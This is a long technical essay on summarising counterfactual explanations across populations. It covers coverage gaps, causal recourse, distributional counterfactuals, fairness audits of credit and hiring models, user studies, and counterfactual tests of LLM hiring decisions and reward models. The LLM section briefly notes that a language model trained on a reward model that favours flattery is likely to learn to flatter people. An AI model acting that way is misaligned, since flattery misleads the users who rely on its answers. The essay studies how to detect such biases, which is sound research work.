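An average over counterfactuals can't include people for whom the search found none. Suppose that half the counterfactuals in a population change income, but that the search succeeded for only 60 per cent of the people. A pooled count still gives income a frequency of 0.5. If the search had succeeded for everyone, the frequency could have been anything from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on what the missing people needed. In general, if the search succeeds for a share c of the people and their average frequency is F, the limits are

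c · F and c · F + (1 − c)

The share c can be very small. Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, ran DiCE on three kinds of model trained on the HELOC credit data and on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. These are the shares of DiCE's altered records that received the wanted prediction:

| Model | HELOC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% | 97.4% |
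| Deep neural network | 79.6% | 93.9% |
| Radial basis function network | 17.4% | 0.1% |

The three models were about equally accurate on each dataset, so an analyst could not have predicted the failures from accuracy. With 17.4 per cent success, a frequency of 0.5 among the successes could mean anything from 0.09 to 0.91 for the whole group. With 0.1 per cent success, the count would give almost no information about the population.

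A counterfactual may be missing because none exists or because the search failed to find one. Here most were missing because the search failed, since Cao and colleagues' own method got the wanted prediction for 96 per cent of the altered records on the same HELOC model and 91 per cent on the COMPAS model. An analyst should therefore report c with every frequency, try a second generator on the people without a counterfactual, and compare their records with everyone else's. If most of these people are far below the approval threshold, the frequencies describe only the easier cases.

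### Five accidents at a time

Breaking the population into groups is another way to recover what an average loses. Keshtmand and colleagues did this for severe accidents in Addis Ababa. To form each group, which they called a region, they picked one accident that met a condition, such as the driver having more than ten years' experience, and added the four most similar accidents that met the same condition. They measured similarity by counting the features on which two records agreed. They generated ten counterfactuals for each accident, giving 50 per region.

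The regions differed in plausible ways. Weather was the feature that changed most often in the rainy region but seldom changed in the region with normal weather, so its population-wide frequency of 0.22 describes neither region well. For drivers with less than a year's experience, driving experience changed most often. Road surface mattered little in all four regions.

Keshtmand and colleagues also measured the correlation between the regional and population-wide frequencies across the nine features. It was 0.35 for one of the two regions defined by driving experience and 0.50 for the other. The paper's plots assign 0.35 to the experienced drivers, but its description of that plot conflicts with its table for the region, so the labels may be swapped. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that population-wide explanations may not apply well to every subset of the data.

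That may be true, but five accidents are too few to show it. Seven of the nine population-wide frequencies lie between 0.20 and 0.33. The standard deviations across accidents are mostly above 0.20, so an average over five accidents has a typical error of about 0.1, which is larger than most of the differences between features.

Five accidents picked at random from the whole population would therefore correlate with the population-wide frequencies at only about 0.6, and often lower. Correlations of 0.35 and 0.50 are not clearly different from that. The researchers could test this without generating new counterfactuals by drawing many random groups of five from the 200 accidents they already explained and recording how often the correlation falls below 0.35, although larger regions would help more.

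### Would less experience make accidents milder?

For the experienced drivers, Keshtmand and colleagues compared the most common value of each feature before and after the changes. All five drivers originally had "above 10 years" of experience, but only 58 per cent of the counterfactuals kept that value. There is no higher category, so Keshtmand and colleagues take the result to suggest that less experience would make an accident less severe. They find this surprising and suggest overconfidence may explain it. They add that drivers could be retested some years after getting their licence, but they want experts to examine the finding before anyone draws firm conclusions.

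The result also shows why the direction of a change matters. The population-wide frequency of 0.34 for driving experience combines novices, whose lack of experience appeared to be the problem, with veterans whose counterfactuals reduced their experience.

It isn't clear that lowering the veterans' experience was necessary to change the model's prediction. The table implies that the average counterfactual in this region changed at least 2.7 features. For instance, the most common vehicle movement changed from a turnover to going straight, which could easily explain a milder prediction. Restoring "above 10 years" in the 21 counterfactuals that changed it and rerunning the model would show how many of them needed the change.

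Even if all 21 did, this would only be a fact about a random forest. Wachter and colleagues compare counterfactuals to statements about what someone believes, which can be accurate even when the belief is false. The forest's predictions could also match its data even if experience doesn't make anyone's driving worse, because of how the data was collected.

The size and dates of the dataset match the police records that Bedane (2024) published as *Road Traffic Accident Dataset of Addis Ababa City*. They cover accidents but no journeys that ended safely. Suppose, with invented figures, that experience prevents minor accidents even better than it prevents severe ones:

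| Drivers | Minor accidents | Severe accidents | Share of accidents that are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with under 1 year's experience | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 with over 10 years' experience | 15 | 5 | 25% |

Experience halves the number of severe accidents here, yet a model trained only on accidents would correctly learn that experienced drivers' accidents are more often severe. Experienced drivers may also be more likely to drive buses or lorries, and FLEX's ranking doesn't include vehicle type. Both explanations are at least as plausible as overconfidence. Distinguishing between them would require data that the counterfactuals don't provide, on drivers who had no accident and on the vehicles involved.

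### When one feature changes another

Differences between the model and the world also affect advice, because features in a record can depend on one another. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might find a better-paid job, which resets the length of employment and may lead to another refusal. An applicant who waits for a pay rise improves on both features and may need a smaller rise than the one given in the explanation.

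A population-wide count of the features that counterfactuals change can hide a feature that every applicant needs to keep. Suppose every applicant would be approved with a higher income, but only if they kept their length of employment. Every counterfactual raises income and leaves length of employment alone, so length of employment has a frequency of zero, and a reader may conclude that it doesn't matter. To find features like this, an analyst could set length of employment to zero in each counterfactual and report how many still lead to approval.

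The count can even pick out the wrong feature to act on. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a model that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, counting savings five times, and needs $225,000. The nearest counterfactual raises savings to $30,000. Raising salary alone would take another $25,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a pay rise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which brings the total to exactly $225,000. Karimi and colleagues measure the size of a change relative to the feature's range, and by that measure the pay rise is about half as large as the $5,000 increase in savings.

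If every applicant were like this one, the change frequency would be 1 for savings and 0 for salary, even though the easiest action for everyone would be to earn more. Counting actions instead of changed features would reverse these frequencies.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual record only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also estimated how much extra effort results from ignoring such effects, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky borrowers in the German Credit data. They assumed that age and gender influence the amount borrowed, which influences the repayment period. With a logistic regression, actions taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than actions chosen to account for these influences. With a decision tree, they required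 on average 65 per cent more.

Under the ordinary counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years. With the causal links included, he could wait one year and apply for $800 less. The causal method can't do worse on its own measure, because it can always return the same action as the ordinary method. Only the size of the gap is therefore informative, and that depends on whether the assumed links are right.

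Costs also differ between people, as Barocas and colleagues stress. Someone who started a job last month loses little length of employment by changing jobs, while someone who has been there for four years loses a lot. An average cost combines both cases into one number.

### Moving a whole distribution

Cao and colleagues propose summarizing a model with a distributional counterfactual instead of an average of individual counterfactuals. A distributional counterfactual is an altered population that stays close to the original but produces the wanted distribution of predictions. In their example, a shop's model predicts each customer's spending from discounts and product recommendations. The shop wants to know how the distribution of discounts and recommendations would have to change for predicted spending to follow a different distribution.

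To measure closeness, they use optimal transport, which finds the least costly way to turn one distribution into another. For a single number per person, such as predicted risk, this means sorting both sets of values and comparing the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on:

W²(Y, Y*) = ∫₀¹ (F_Y⁻¹(q) − F_Y*⁻¹(q))² dq

F⁻¹(q) is the value that a share q of the population falls below. If three applicants have predicted risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average of their squares is about 0.14. Most of that comes from the riskiest applicant, whose high risk cannot be seen from the average risk of 0.5.

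People's records have many features, so they can't be sorted this way. The method instead combines the features into a single number using many random sets of weights, measures the distance for each, and averages the results. This is the sliced distance, SW². For an original population X and an altered population X′, the search then minimises

(1 − η) · SW²(X′, X) + η · W²(f(X′), Y*)

The first term keeps the population similar, and the second moves its predictions towards the target Y*. The analyst sets a limit for each distance. Because the data are only a sample, the method calculates an upper bound for each distance and accepts the altered population only if both bounds are within the limits. The experiments use 95 per cent confidence bounds. During the search, the method adjusts η to give more weight to whichever limit is harder to meet.

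In a test on 100 German Credit applicants, the target was the risk pattern of a group of very safe customers. Altering the applicants' features lowered their average predicted risk from 31.3 to 17.5 per cent and left the distribution of those features much the same. A bank could reach the same average by making safe applicants even safer and leaving the riskiest unchanged. Setting a target for the whole distribution of risk discourages that. The sliced distance also accounts for combinations of features, so it penalises an altered population that pairs high incomes with large debts if the original one didn't.

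The distances don't depend on which person has which values. Suppose one applicant earns £20,000 and another earns £40,000, and the altered population swaps their incomes. The distribution is the same as before, so the distance is zero, even though one of them has lost half their income. The transport plan, which records how the method matches original records with altered ones, can reveal such swaps. On data about heart disease, Cao and colleagues found that most people's original records were matched with their own altered records, but the order of people's predicted risks changed more. Slides for *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (You, 2025) list the information in these plans as an open problem.

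A pattern in a model's predictions may still not hold in the world. In the German Credit data, Cao and colleagues found that borrowing more lowered the predicted risk for younger applicants. They explain that many people in their twenties had taken small loans and were marked as high risk because of their age, and that the model had wrongly linked the risk to the small loans. The finding is useful for understanding the model, but it is not a reason to advise a young applicant to borrow more.

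The original search also relies on gradient descent, so it can't handle random forests. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same two distances but searches by trial and error. It splits the total being minimised into a score for each person, and in each round it alters only the k people with the highest scores. It tries several alterations and keeps the best, or leaves the population unchanged if none is an improvement.

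On HELOC with tree-based models, DISCOVER's predictions were on average 0.160 from the target, compared with 0.232 for DiCE and 0.114 for GLOBE-CE. GLOBE-CE came closest but moved the population's features by 6.66 on the input measure, compared with 0.05 for DISCOVER. Altering fewer people at a time also made DISCOVER's search steadier. In a test on COMPAS, the search settled smoothly with k = 3 but fluctuated widely with k = 10.

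The scores add some individual detail to the summary by showing whether a few people account for most of the remaining distance. A high score can mean that the method has already changed a person's record a lot, or that the person's prediction is still far from the target. Publishing the two parts of the score separately would show which. The limit of k applies to each round, and different people can have the highest scores in later rounds, so the final population may contain many more than k altered records.

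## Can a summary show that a model treats groups unequally?

Researchers often recommend summaries for auditing, especially for checking whether a model treats people differently because of race or sex, either in its decisions or in the recourse it offers. Decisions are unequal if the model refuses one group more often, or refuses a woman it would have approved as a man. Recourse is unequal if refused members of one group have to do more to get approved than refused members of another.

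A model can be biased against women in its decisions and against men in its recourse. Ley and colleagues built a small decision tree with this property to test GLOBE-CE. Its rules are stricter for women, because a rejected woman with no job, property or savings must get all three, while a rejected man needs only the job and the property. Other rejected people need only healthcare. Each change costs 1:

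| Change needed | Cost | Share of rejected men | Share of rejected women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a job and property | 2 | 90% | n/a |
| Get a job, property and savings | 3 | n/a | 10% |
| Get healthcare | 1 | 10% | 90% |

The average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 for men and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for women. The average is higher for men because 90% of rejected men face the harder of their two rules, while only 10% of rejected women face the harder of theirs. If the same share p of each group faced the harder rule, the averages would be 1 + p for men and 1 + 2p for women, so women would be worse off.

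A stricter rule for one group can lower the average change that its refused members need for approval. Suppose a bank approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £32,000. Four men and four women apply, and in each group one person earns £20,000 and three earn £31,000. The bank refuses one man, who needs £10,000 more. It refuses all four women, who need £12,000, £1,000, £1,000 and £1,000, or £3,750 on average. Recourse therefore looks easier for women, although they must earn £2,000 more than men to be approved. If approved applicants are counted as needing nothing, the averages are £2,500 for men and £3,750 for women. An auditor who compares recourse should therefore also report approval rates.

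### Differences that come from the search

These averages are correct only if the search finds the easiest change for everyone. Ley and colleagues point out that a poor search can make an auditor see a bias that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and that low coverage can do the same. For example:

| Problem | True average cost, group A | True average cost, group B | Reported for A | Reported for B |
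|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search misses B's easiest changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Search misses A's easiest changes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Summary leaves out the harder half of B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Summary leaves out the harder half of B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, half of group B needs a change that costs 1 and the other half needs one that costs 5. The third row indicates a bias against A that doesn't exist, and the fourth does not show a real bias against B.

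Such errors are especially likely for small groups. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide a bias against groups with few members in the data, or report a bias that isn't there. They recommend running it several times with different settings and printing each rule's success rate next to the rule. Chance can also favour one group when a method tries random changes, so Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same random directions on both groups. An auditor can also apply the best direction found for one group to the other. If it works better than the other group's own direction, the search missed a better direction for that group.

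### Averages and budgets

The simplest measure of unequal recourse is the difference between the groups' average costs. Researchers call a group's average cost its burden. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that the average can include everyone the model refused or only those it refused wrongly, depending on what the auditor means by unfair. A bank might argue that only refused applicants who would have repaid should count, but it seldom knows who they are because it didn't lend to them.

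One extreme case can decide which group has the higher average. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose model has turned down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two races. The average cost of recourse is 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so the model seems slightly unfair to race 1. But one employee of race 1 has a cost of 6, and the other four average only 1.25.

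Suppose nobody can realistically manage a change larger than 2. Then 80 per cent of race 1 can get promoted but only 60 per cent of race 0, and the model seems unfair to race 0. The average is also correct, but it includes how far the worst-off employee has to go, whereas these percentages measure only how many people can get promoted within the limit.

To avoid choosing a budget, an auditor can compare the shares at every possible budget and take the largest gap. Kavouras and colleagues treat the model as fair if this gap is below

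√( −ln(α/2) · (n₀ + n₁) / (2 · n₀ · n₁) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and α is usually 0.05. With five people per group, the limit is 86 percentage points, so the difference between 60 and 80 per cent could easily be chance. With 200 per group, it falls to 14 points. A small audit can therefore pass a very unfair model.

An average over a whole group can also hide a subgroup that is treated badly. *FACEGroup* (2024) splits each group into clusters of similar people and measures what it takes to cover everyone in a cluster. In one audit, the clusters of Black people had the highest requirements in both groups compared, so they faced the greatest barriers to a favourable decision. Comparing the two groups only as wholes could have missed this.

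### Which features hold a group back?

Knowing that one group needs larger changes than another to flip the decision doesn't show why. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) looks for the cause by comparing which features flip the decision in each group. It first checks for explicit bias, where the model uses the protected attribute directly. For each refused person, it changes only that attribute, such as sex, and tests whether the decision flips.

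A model without access to sex can still disadvantage women through other features, which Goethals and colleagues call implicit bias. To find it, they remove the protected attribute, retrain the model and change one remaining feature at a time. For feature j and group g,

CoF(j, g) = share of g's refused members for whom changing j alone flips the decision

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

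They illustrate this with five boys and five girls. The model predicts that a student will fail if the student attends School 2 or has a low IQ, which gives four girls and three boys a failing prediction:

| Feature changed | Girls whose prediction flips | Boys whose prediction flips | PreCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 67 points |
| IQ | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | −33 points |
| Hobby | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

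The third boy attends School 2 and also has a low IQ, so no single change helps him. Hobby is the feature most closely linked to gender in this data, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it. A method that only looks for features that could statistically account for the gap between boys and girls would have attributed the whole gap to hobby.

Goethals and colleagues applied both tests to random forests trained on five datasets. The last three columns give the gap in favourable predictions, in percentage points, between the unprotected and the protected group:

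| Dataset | Decisions that flip with the protected attribute alone | Highest PreCoF | Gap, full model | Gap without protected attribute | Gap also without top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 13 women, 1 man | marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, 0 locals | national group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Crime in US communities | none | births to unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
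| Student grades | 3 boys, 0 girls | school | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law school | 45 non-white, 3 white | entrance exam score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The student model was explicitly biased against boys and implicitly biased against girls. Girls had better grades on average, but more of them attended the school with lower grades, and the model relied heavily on the school. Removing gender from the data widened the gap, because the model could no longer use the fact that girls did better at both schools.

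The Catalan result is the clearest. National group nearly duplicates foreign status, and removing it almost eliminated the gap while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. The law school result is harder to judge, because exam scores may measure ability, unequal schooling or both. Goethals and colleagues leave such judgments to policymakers and use PreCoF only to show them which features to discuss.

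PreCoF tries changing each feature in turn, using up to ten common values for a categorical feature and the deciles for a numeric one. Its results therefore don't depend on a generator's search order. The rankings for the hospital admissions model did, and the model looked fair under one method and questionable under another. When Goethals and colleagues used the generator NICE instead, they found broadly the same patterns but missed some cases of explicit bias.

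PreCoF is limited because it tests only one change at a time. If one group is much further from approval, single changes will seldom help its members, and every feature will seem to matter less for them. This happened on COMPAS, where every feature flipped decisions less often for African Americans than for other people. An auditor could easily take this as favorable to African Americans when it means the opposite. Reporting the share of each group for whom no single change works would prevent that mistake.

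PreCoF also needs large groups. Goethals and colleagues left out the German Credit data because too few people in each group had an unfavourable prediction. Several studies in this field use that dataset, some to demonstrate audits.

### Searching for unfair subgroups

An auditor may not know in advance which women or men a model treats badly. Kavouras and colleagues built FACTS to search for them. It lists subgroups defined by combinations of characteristics that are common among refused people of both sexes, such as "married, full-time, clerical work". It then takes combinations common among approved people as possible actions and tries each suitable one on the women and the men in each subgroup.

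Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features that an action changes, so the action has the same cost for all of them. A badly chosen cost function therefore can't directly favour one sex. Some of FACTS's measures don't use cost and compare only how many people of each sex an action helps or how many good actions each sex has.

FACTS can also treat an action as something an organisation does for a whole group. In the promotion example, three employees of each race might face the same costs, but those of one race need to win more valuable projects and those of the other need to work faster. A training programme that helps with only one of these would get two of the three employees of one race promoted and none of the other, a difference that average costs would not show.

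Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on a logistic regression model of the Adult income data. The table gives the results for three subgroups, each of which was the most unfair of all under at least one measure:

| Subgroup | Cost of an action that works for 30% | Cost of an action that works for 70% | Gap in the share who can be helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, never married, aged 41 to 50, not living in a family | fair | biased against men (infinite) | 11 points |
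| White, married, full-time private-sector clerical workers | fair | biased against women (2) | 0.04 points |
| Sales workers aged 41 to 50 | biased against women (infinite) | fair | 32 points |

An infinite score means one sex has an action that reaches the threshold and the other has none. Among the sales workers, moving into management works for 40 per cent of men, while no action works for even 30 per cent of women. At the 70 per cent threshold, the model counts as fair because neither sex has an action that works that often, so a "fair" verdict can mean that recourse is equally poor for everyone.

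Some of these disagreements come from the thresholds, though Kavouras and colleagues are partly right that they show the measures capture different aspects of unfairness. In the first subgroup, the best action listed for women works for 70.49 per cent of them, which fits 43 of 61 women. If it had failed for one more woman, it would have missed the threshold, and the infinite bias against men would have disappeared unless another action reached it. In the second subgroup, men have six more actions than women that reach 70 per cent, but most of the men's actions work for exactly 70 per cent.

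FACTS also compares more than 10,000 subgroups, since one of these three ranks 10,063rd on one measure. With that many comparisons, the top of the list will include some large differences that arose by chance. An auditor could check for this by shuffling the labels "man" and "woman" among the refused people and rerunning the comparison. If the shuffled data often produce gaps as large as the real ones, the real gaps are weak evidence.

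More recently, Chatzis and colleagues report that SOGAR's summaries recovered the gender bias in the Adult data. This is a useful check, but researchers already knew about that bias. Knowing how often SOGAR reports bias in a model that has none would be more informative. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares credit applicants with similar merits across demographic groups and checks whether their explanations agree. This matching makes it less likely that a difference arises merely because one group has more applicants near the threshold, but an auditor still has to decide what counts as merit.

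### Do people read summaries correctly?

Even an accurate summary is useful only if auditors understand it. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested understanding with 21 participants. They built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as everyone else, and showed each participant either AReS's rules or an average of individual explanations. They then asked participants whether the model was biased and, if so, how.

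Of the participants who saw AReS's rules, 90 per cent detected the bias and 70 per cent described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averaged explanations, two detected it and none described it correctly. These figures imply that each group had ten people after one exclusion. The study is large enough to detect this difference, although *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* questions whether such a small study can. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap as large as nine detections against two would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

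The larger problem is the choice of model. Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote it as a set of two-level rules, the same format that AReS uses for its summaries, so AReS had an unusually easy model to explain. They then planted racial biases in two ordinary models and recruited 36 more participants:

| Model | Detected bias, AReS | Detected bias, averaged explanations | Described it, AReS | Described it, averaged explanations |
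|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set (first study) | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

With logistic regression, AReS gave no advantage in detecting the bias, as expected, because individual explanations combine well when the model is linear. The percentages are consistent with nine people per group. With groups that small, a gap at least as large as the one for the neural network, eight people against four, would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

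Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and showed half of them explanations from AReS and half explanations from GLOBE-CE. Seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. After making the groups equal, the researchers had 16 usable participants:

| Model | Saw a bias, AReS | Described it correctly, AReS | Saw a bias, GLOBE-CE | Described it correctly, GLOBE-CE |
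|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with healthcare rule | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Model biased against foreign workers | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the decision tree, both groups of readers saw the same rules, but the GLOBE-CE version also gave each rule's cost and the share of people it applied to. Without those figures, readers could see that women sometimes needed three changes and men only two, but not that few women were in that position. Seven of the eight readers given the AReS version saw a bias, but none of them could correctly explain what was wrong with the recourse. This part of the study is good evidence for printing the shares, which would be easy to add to AReS, but it provides little evidence about GLOBE-CE's search.

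Ley and colleagues trained the second model on credit data to which they had added an invented group of foreign workers with higher recourse costs. GLOBE-CE came close to the lowest possible costs, which were known. Of the 16 people tested, five succeeded with GLOBE-CE and one with AReS, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

Both research teams tested their own methods, chose the models and wrote the explanations. Every model they showed participants was biased, so the studies can't show how often summaries make people suspect a fair model. Someone who answered "yes, it's biased" every time would have had a perfect detection score. Participants' descriptions of the bias are better evidence than the detection rates because they are less likely to be right by luck.

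People may not understand the question they are asked. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) asked US adults to judge which of two text classifiers was less biased about gender, using a description based on 500 texts with altered gender words. The researchers had to screen participants for at least a minimal understanding of bias in AI models, which the task required. The seven failures among Ley and colleagues' 24 participants suggest that technical training doesn't solve this problem.

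The largest study of shared explanations tested prediction, not bias detection. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and colleagues asked 207 people to predict a model's decisions about who earned more than 50,000 dollars. During training, some participants saw a separate counterfactual for each person. Others saw the same target values, such as a 50-hour week and a bachelor's degree, reused for five similar people. The rest saw these shared values plus a hint that the person belonged to a group. All participants then predicted the model's decisions in 40 new cases without explanations.

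Average accuracy was 81.6 per cent with separate counterfactuals, 83.9 per cent with shared ones and 83.2 per cent with shared ones and the hint. The differences were not significant in the main test. Warren and colleagues also tested for a steady rise across the three groups and found a significant trend. They conclude that shared counterfactuals give "modest but definite" improvements. "Definite" is too strong, because the hint was supposed to help further and average accuracy was slightly lower with it. But participants were already about 80 per cent accurate during training, which left little room for any explanation to help.

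Newer studies are larger or more realistic but don't fill the gap. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated individual counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with a model's advice, and with advice plus a statement of how biased the model was. The paper reports that the statements made people's decisions fairer. But the researchers generated these statements at random, so the study shows how people respond to a warning about bias and doesn't test whether a summary can be used to produce a correct warning.

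Rawal and Lakkaraju advise auditors to use AReS to decide whether a model needs closer investigation, not as concrete evidence of unfairness. That investigation would be short for the decision tree with the healthcare rule. Changing only each applicant's recorded sex would reveal the stricter rules for women, and counting how many rejected people each rule applies to would reveal the higher average cost for men.

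## Pooled counterfactuals for language models

A loan application written as a letter has no fixed set of features, unlike a loan record with a column for income. The output of a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and writes text, might depend on the applicant's name, spelling or tone, and nobody can list every such feature in advance. The analyst therefore chooses one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the length of an answer, and makes two versions of each text that differ only in that attribute. Running the model on both versions of many texts shows how much the attribute changes the output on average.

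Some studies apply this method to decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Others apply it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model gives extra points for flattery, a language model trained on its scores is likely to learn to flatter.

For a few attributes, the edit is exact. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) builds 24,024 pairs of job applicants. The applicants in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their names are distinctively Black or White. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) swaps names on 60 Japanese résumés and tests five LLMs. The models favoured women, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of this preference. Instructing the models to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference.

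### The average effect and the necessity score

Write x(1) for the version of a text with the attribute, x(0) for the version without it, and M for the model's output. Over n texts,

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ M(xᵢ(1)) − M(xᵢ(0)) ]

For a reward model, M is a score. For a yes/no decision, M is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the average effect is the difference between two approval rates.

The necessity score also changes one thing and checks the output, but it counts flips from one starting point and doesn't subtract flips in the other direction. Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's:

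| | Approved with a man's name | Refused with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a woman's name | 40 | 12 |
| Refused with a woman's name | 8 | 40 |

Across 100 applications, switching from a man's name to a woman's gains 12 approvals and loses 8, so its average effect is 4 percentage points. Of the 52 applications refused with a man's name, 12 are approved with a woman's name, so the necessity of the man's name for refusal is 23 per cent. If the switch gained 12 approvals and lost 12, the average effect would be zero, although 24 of the 100 decisions would change.

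One advantage of the average is that random changes in the model's decisions tend to cancel out. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different decisions on different runs. If a model approves an applicant half the time, two runs on the same unedited text will give different decisions half the time. These random flips inflate a necessity score, so an analyst would have to run each version several times to estimate necessity properly.

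### Rewriting twice

Swapping a name can't change a text's length or tone, so researchers ask an LLM to rewrite the text. They generally don't rely on the model under study to write the counterfactuals used to explain it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models asked for a counterfactual usually changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would flip their own prediction, they usually changed too little to do so.

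A separate rewriter also makes changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how much this can matter with an attribute that should be irrelevant, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its first letter. One review got these rewards:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Spelling | Reward |
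|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | many mistakes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | corrected | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | corrected | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, which explains the difference. RATE has the LLM rewrite the text again to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, so the estimated effect is zero.

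Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w, and R for the reward. RATE averages these differences:

- if y has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct if two conditions hold. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the attribute's effect. The first condition is easy to break. Suppose the rewriter inserts a factual error whenever it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one, and the error lowers the reward by half a point. Every long version then contains an error, so RATE underestimates the effect of length by half a point, no matter how many texts the analyst uses.

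LLMs sometimes invent facts when they rewrite text. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had LLMs rewrite patients' accounts of their illnesses before answering medical questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 39 per cent of the rewrites contained invented details. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words in the vowel test, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero. They then applied RATE to leading reward models. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers made length look far more important than RATE did. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

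*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) avoids rewriting by modeling the rest of the text statistically. It also measures how sensitive the estimate is to anything the statistical model leaves out.

### Should everything else stay the same?

Keeping the rest of a text fixed isn't always the right aim, for the same reason as with tabular data. If gender affects the jobs people get, changing only the pronouns in a man's personal statement doesn't produce the statement he would have written as a woman.

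In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built datasets that include these knock-on effects. For job applications, they drew a causal diagram in which gender influences education and work experience, and GPT-4o wrote a personal statement from each applicant's values for the variables in the diagram. To make a counterfactual, they changed one value, recalculated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and background details.

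They used these pairs to test methods that estimate which changes affect a model's predictions most. Estimates based on an LLM's edits of the existing text ranked two changes correctly 49 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Estimates based on matching, which finds a similar existing text with the new value, were correct 74 per cent of the time. This comparison favours matching, because the matched texts come from the same process as the reference counterfactuals. On an earlier benchmark, where people had written the counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews, LLM edits had done better than matching.

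As with tables, an auditor who only wants to know whether a model responds to a woman's name should still make the narrow edit.

### What reward models respond to

A reward model's score means little on its own, so Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) compare pairs of answers to the same prompt in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They use GPT-4o to make the preferred answer worse on one of 15 attributes, such as relevance or harmlessness, and check whether the reward model now prefers the other answer. Separately, they improve the rejected answer and check whether the model now prefers it. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which the preference flips, which is close to a necessity score.

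The researchers tested three small reward models on up to 500 pairs from each of three datasets. On the dataset about harmful requests, one model was most sensitive to harmlessness and three related attributes. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, which suggests that the method detects real differences.

A flip rate also depends on how far apart the two answers were initially. In 98 per cent of pairs from one dataset, at least one of the 15 improvements made the rejected answer win, compared with only 39 per cent from another. Because Jiang and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, some flips may come from unintended changes.

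*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses RATE's double rewriting and compares models' preferences with people's. It tests length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models and three LLM judges choose between two versions of each answer, and the majority vote of three people is taken as the human preference.

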